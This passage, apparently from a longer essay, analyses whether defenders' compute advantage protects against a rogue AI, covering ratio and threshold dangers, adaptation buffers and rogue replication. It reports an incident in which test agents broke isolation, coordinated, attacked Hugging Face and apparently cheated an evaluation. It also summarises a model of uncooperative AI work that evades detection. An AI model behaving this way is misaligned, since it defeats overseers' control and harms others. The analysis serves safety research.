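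Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had elsewhere described safe AI systems as following much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that follows only such wishes may be safe, but it won't win a contest. Christiano replied that he had been describing one step in training, and that the finished system would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful. The exchange did not settle whether anyone can build such a system. Until someone does, defenders must choose between AI that waits for people to understand each step, which wastes much of their compute, and AI that acts on its own, which they may not be able to trust.

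Carlsmith, in a later talk, worries that the assumption could fail even after people have solved alignment. Someone who values beauty or the relief of suffering will eventually want to spend resources on them, while someone with "locust-like" values, who seeks growth and power for their own sake, can reinvest indefinitely. This difference could matter a great deal over centuries, but it matters much less in the first years of a contest with a small rogue AI, when the defenders can postpone that spending.

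### Contests in which the ratio counts

In a contest over money, political influence or the security of a network, what one side can achieve depends on what the other side does. Call the danger of losing such a contest a ratio danger. Let L/U be the ratio of legitimate to rogue compute, d the share of legitimate compute that goes to defence, and h the defenders' handicap, meaning how many times as much compute they need to have the same effect. The defenders are ahead when

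(L / U) × d > h.

If all the legitimate compute goes to defence, a compute advantage of 1,500 to 1 offsets any handicap below 1,500. If only 1 per cent does, the advantage offsets a handicap of up to 15. Handicaps multiply, so it would not take much to exceed 15. If legal review and slow decisions halve the value of the defenders' work, and defending takes ten times as much effort as attacking, the combined handicap is 20 and the defenders lose.

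The 1 per cent figure is an illustration, but it is closer to normal conditions than 100 per cent. If the owners of the other chips raised the share to 10 per cent in an emergency, the ratio would rise from 15 to 150, and a rogue AI has no comparable reserve. But the owners would first have to notice the emergency, and each company would have to give up revenue for a benefit that mostly went to others.

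Some of the other 99 per cent also helps the defenders, because it trains the next frontier model, which they can then run. They might have only 15 times as many copies as the rogue AI, but each copy would be of a better model.

A better model gives a large advantage where people compete directly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when nobody else had anything like it. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 now would lose to people with the same idea and a current model. A rogue AI with last year's capability would be in a similar position. It would compete for money with legitimate companies using frontier models and criminals using the same open-weight models, among others, and all of them would also be bidding for chips.

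Network security is harder to judge, because the two sides do different things. In an invented example, 1,000 widely used programs each have one serious flaw. The rogue AI can search one program a day. The defenders, with a 15-fold advantage, can search 15 a day and need 67 days to search them all. If both start on the same day and choose programs at random, the rogue AI will find about 33 flaws before the defenders do. If the defenders used all of their 1,500-fold advantage, they would finish within a day and the rogue AI would probably find nothing.

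That assumes a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defenders find it. Suppose instead that users take 30 days to install each repair. The rogue AI then finds a working flaw on each of the first 30 days, however fast the defenders search. It finds about 63 in all if the defenders search 15 programs a day, and about 30 if they search 1,500. A hundred times as much compute only halves the number of working flaws the AI finds, because the bottleneck is now the wait for users to install repairs. The repairs can even help the attacker, as Epoch AI found when an open-weight model turned Firefox's security fixes into working exploits before users had the updates.

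A head start helps more. If the defenders began 97 days before the rogue AI, they would have found every flaw and users would have installed every repair before it started. Ninety-seven days is near the low end of the measured lags for open-weight models. Real software would be harder to protect than the software in this example, because a program can have many flaws, two searchers may find different ones, and some users never install updates.

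### One success or one mistake

People often object that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Better defence would have to cut the chance per attempt to about one in ten thousand to bring that figure below 10 per cent. Large numbers of attempts therefore favour the attacker, and a small pool of chips can make many attempts if each takes little compute.

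The objection is weaker for attacks that need many steps, because the defender may have to notice only one of them. AISI's simulated company network, for example, took 32 steps to defeat, though nobody was defending it. If a defender had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, an intruder would get through all 32 unnoticed in about 19 per cent of attempts. If the chance were 10 per cent, that would fall to 3 per cent. Monitoring every step of every connection takes a lot of compute, so having far more copies of a model is an advantage here.

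Detecting an intruder helps only if someone then acts, and acting quickly may matter more than running more AIs. A defender whose AI can cut off a suspicious connection immediately will do better than one whose AI must wait for a manager's approval. But giving AI that authority means trusting it not to cut off a hospital by mistake or turn against its owners. A government might reasonably refuse, and it should then not expect the full benefit of its compute advantage.

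### Dangers that need only a fixed level of capability

Threshold dangers are those that need only a fixed level of capability, such as a model's help with making a pathogen. A better model elsewhere doesn't take that help away, even if there are a million copies of it.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes the same two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can watch the largest training runs, because only a few organisations can afford them. But a fixed capability that a government wants to keep away from terrorists gets cheaper every year. Toner counts the help AI could give with biological weapons and with hacking critical infrastructure as fixed capabilities.

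Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first, inspectors would only have to track large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would have to become more intrusive each year and would still work less well. She therefore thinks that trying indefinitely to keep such capabilities from spreading would be ineffective and dangerous to freedom.

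A compute advantage still has some value against threshold dangers. Toner discusses the argument that a stronger model can protect against a weaker one, for example by designing vaccines against viruses the weaker one helped engineer. She thinks this would work to some extent in some cases.

The limit comes from the parts of a defence that don't run on chips. Suppose that responding to a new virus takes twelve months, made up of three months of research that AI can speed up and nine months of trials, manufacturing and distribution that it can't. If AI makes the research s times as fast, the response takes

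9 + 3 / s months.

A 15-fold speed-up cuts the total to 9.2 months, and a 1,500-fold speed-up cuts it to just over 9, a further saving of six days. AI might also shorten the trials or the manufacturing, but only by changing how people do them, which more chips alone would not do.

The same danger can depend on a threshold of capability at one stage and on the ratio of the defenders' compute to the rogue AI's at another. Finding a first flaw in a power company's software may need only a fixed level of capability. Staying inside the company's network depends on the ratio, because the defenders are searching for the intruder. Once someone has released a pathogen, by contrast, nearly everything about it depends on a threshold. The case for relying on a compute advantage is therefore strongest for dangers that unfold slowly and leave the defenders chances to respond.

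### Using the lead

If the ratio doesn't help much against threshold dangers, the lead in time might. Toner's term for this lead is an adaptation buffer. It is longer than the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, because it starts as soon as people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming. It ends when bad actors can get that capability:

buffer = advance warning + time for the capability to spread.

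Open-weight models have recently been three to seven months behind the best closed ones. If tests of unfinished models gave six months' warning of a capability, the buffer would be nine to 13 months. If bad actors had to train the model themselves, the buffer would be years.

Toner gives examples of what governments and companies could do in that time, while stressing that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology. For cybersecurity, they could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Many of these measures need no AI, so even a country with few chips could take them.

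Toner also describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to slow the spread of a specific capability for a limited time. She favours the present arrangement, in which companies keep the newest models private and equally good open models follow months or years later. The other is to forecast better. She regards trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons as a good example, and thought in 2025 that there had already been warning of models that could help novices create known pathogens.

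The plan's weakness is that the buffer may be shorter than the time needed to adapt. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer is ten months, they will be exposed for 14 months. Toner acknowledges that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult. A new technique could also make models already downloaded much better at hacking, with almost no warning. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

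Faster algorithmic progress makes this worse because it shortens the buffer without making hospitals and power companies replace their equipment any faster.

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that it applies to AI systems that try to take control themselves. Societies have often adapted to criminals using powerful tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people. A rogue AI could also watch society's preparations and plan around them, as a clever human enemy would.

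A more basic difficulty is that the defenders' lead depends on outsiders getting capabilities late, and a rogue AI from a frontier laboratory would not be an outsider. If it took its own parameters with it, it would start out as capable as the best models in the world, and the defenders would gain a lead only as developers trained better models. By Epoch AI's index, an escaped frontier model that could not improve itself would take about seven months to fall as far behind as open-weight models were in early 2026.

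Those seven months could be the most dangerous. If a government responded to an escape during that time by halting AI development, it would reduce the chance of a second escape but stop the defenders' lead from growing. Switching off every AI system would be worse, since it would take away the copies that might find the escaped one. But a policy of always building something stronger than the last rogue AI could go on forever, and each new model might itself go rogue.

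### Surviving without winning

A rogue AI that could not win a contest might still be hard to get rid of. METR's November 2024 analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and operate outside human control, used 10,000 H100-equivalents as its benchmark for scale. Its authors disagreed about how seriously to take the threat.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents would be a large operation by ordinary standards. That is about 55 of Nvidia's newer racks, counting each chip in them as about two and a half H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures for long agent tasks, those racks could do the daily work of roughly 5,000 to 50,000 people. Older or scattered hardware would do less.

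The pool would still be tiny beside the legitimate stock. If 16 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, they outnumber the pool 1,600 to 1, and even 1 per cent of the legitimate chips would outnumber it 16 to 1. To reach 5 per cent of the world's running compute, the pool's share would have to grow 80-fold. Even if that share doubled every year, this would take more than six years, and the pool would become much more conspicuous as it grew.

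Many people who think a rogue AI could survive accept all this. They claim that the world could limit the size of such an operation but not eliminate it. Police forces have had trouble eliminating hacker groups and insurgencies, despite great effort. Others argue that a rogue AI would be harder to hide the more it did, because its work would leave evidence, and that it would not be much of a threat if it did little.

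Both claims can be true. A rogue AI that has to stay small to survive is at a disadvantage in any contest for money or influence, so a compute advantage over it protects people in those contests. The advantage does not protect them from dangers that require only a fixed level of capability. Those dangers become more likely the longer the AI survives, because better methods let it do more with the same chips, even as frontier systems pull further ahead.

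Time helps the defenders as well. They can use it to repair software and stockpile vaccines, while an AI that cannot replace its hardware will gradually lose computing power. If governments monitor chip sales more closely, future chips may also be harder to divert than those already sold. Whether a rogue AI gains an advantage by surviving longer therefore depends on whether defences improve faster than AI methods do, and nobody has measured both on the same scale.

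### Ownership is not control

Every ratio so far assumes that a company's chips are all used for the company's purposes. An incident in July 2026 shows why that may be wrong. OpenAI ran many AI agents to test their hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

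The agents did this on infrastructure that their developer ran. They seem to have been trying to cheat on the evaluation, and the incident is not evidence that they wanted power. But anyone sorting the world's compute by owner that week would have counted all the hardware behind the attack as legitimate.

The arithmetic is sensitive to this. If a fraction f of the legitimate side's compute works against its owners, the ratio L/U becomes

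L × (1 − f) / (U + f × L).

The table starts from a ratio of 1,500 to 1.

| Share of legitimate compute working against its owners | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 to 1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 600 to 1 |
| 1 per cent | 93 to 1 |
| 5 per cent | 19 to 1 |

At 5 per cent, the ratio would be almost the same if the rogue AI had no chips of its own. A company would improve its position far more by getting better control of its own systems than by buying chips.

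The table treats all the misbehaving systems as one side with one goal, which is the worst case. Owners can also turn off their own hardware, though not computers they don't know about. This is a large advantage if they discover the misbehavior in time. In the July incident, the agents exchanged messages for about five days. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in a post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

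### How an uncooperative share could grow

In 2026, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published a model of how the balance between cooperative and uncooperative AI work inside AI companies might change. It covers the work AI systems do to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind of work tends to produce systems that do more of the same. The model measures this work in labour, which EleutherAI does not convert into chips.

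A simplified version leaves out human labour and any work that developers throw away. Let q be the present uncooperative share, k the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and O the fraction of uncooperative work that developers find and correct. The uncooperative share of new work is then

(1 − O) × (k × (1 − q) + q).

If k and O are both zero, this equals q and the share never changes. That is a form of the strategy-stealing assumption, which EleutherAI cites as a reason to treat both kinds of work as reproducing equally well. Correction lowers the uncooperative share, while accidents raise it, because cooperative developers can produce an uncooperative system by mistake and the reverse seldom happens.

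The share settles where accidents and corrections balance. In the simplified version, it settles at 17 per cent when k is 5 per cent and O is 20 per cent. Halving the accidents lowers it to 9 per cent, and doubling the corrections instead lowers it to 7 per cent. These inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the formula behaves.

In EleutherAI's full model, O can change. Uncooperative systems work on evading detection, and automation keeps creating new places for things to go wrong. Under the model's central estimates, the uncooperative share of work starts at 5 per cent and settles near 25 per cent, even if no one steals any chips. The ratio of cooperative to uncooperative work would fall from 19:1 to about 3:1.

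EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, AI contributes as much to AI development as people do after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after that. Any one of these changes would be enough to keep it below 10 per cent:

- Accidents happen at about half the estimated rate.
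- Uncooperative work reproduces about 30 per cent less effectively than cooperative work.
- Developers put about three times as much into monitoring.
- Developers fix the problems they know about six times as fast.

However quickly developers make repairs, speed alone leaves the share at about 8 per cent, because they can fix only the problems they have noticed.

The 25 per cent figure is unreliable as a forecast. EleutherAI built the model for conditions in which cooperative work greatly exceeds uncooperative work, and it leaves out much of what would happen if those conditions didn't hold, such as companies moving money into safety or cooperative and uncooperative systems openly fighting. It also assumes that all the misbehaviour seen today spreads to successors. EleutherAI doesn't believe this is true yet but expects it to become more so. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the share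 settles at about 1.5 per cent.

Uncooperative systems may not work with each other either. Two models that each cheat on their tasks may not share an aim, so uncooperative systems with a 25 per cent share would not necessarily act like a single rival with 25 per cent of the labour. The July incident is some evidence that agents with similar problems can cooperate on a large scale, but those agents were all taking the same evaluation.

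Companies could learn something about their position by watching how much misbehaviour they detect. EleutherAI ran its model many times with different plausible inputs, and 35 per cent of the runs ended well. In some runs, when AI's contribution matched people's, detected misbehaviour was no higher than it is today, and 60 per cent of those runs ended well. Of the runs where it was higher, 29 per cent did. Detecting little misbehaviour does not prove safety, because every good run had a bad one that looked almost identical.

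Better audits would help to close that gap. EleutherAI notes that, in Anthropic's published reports, newer audits have found misbehaviour in older models that earlier audits missed. It recommends that companies keep their old models, and records of the work those models did, so that they can continue testing them. If newer audits stop finding anything more in an old model, its developer will have a fair estimate of how much that model misbehaved, but by then newer models will already be doing the work.
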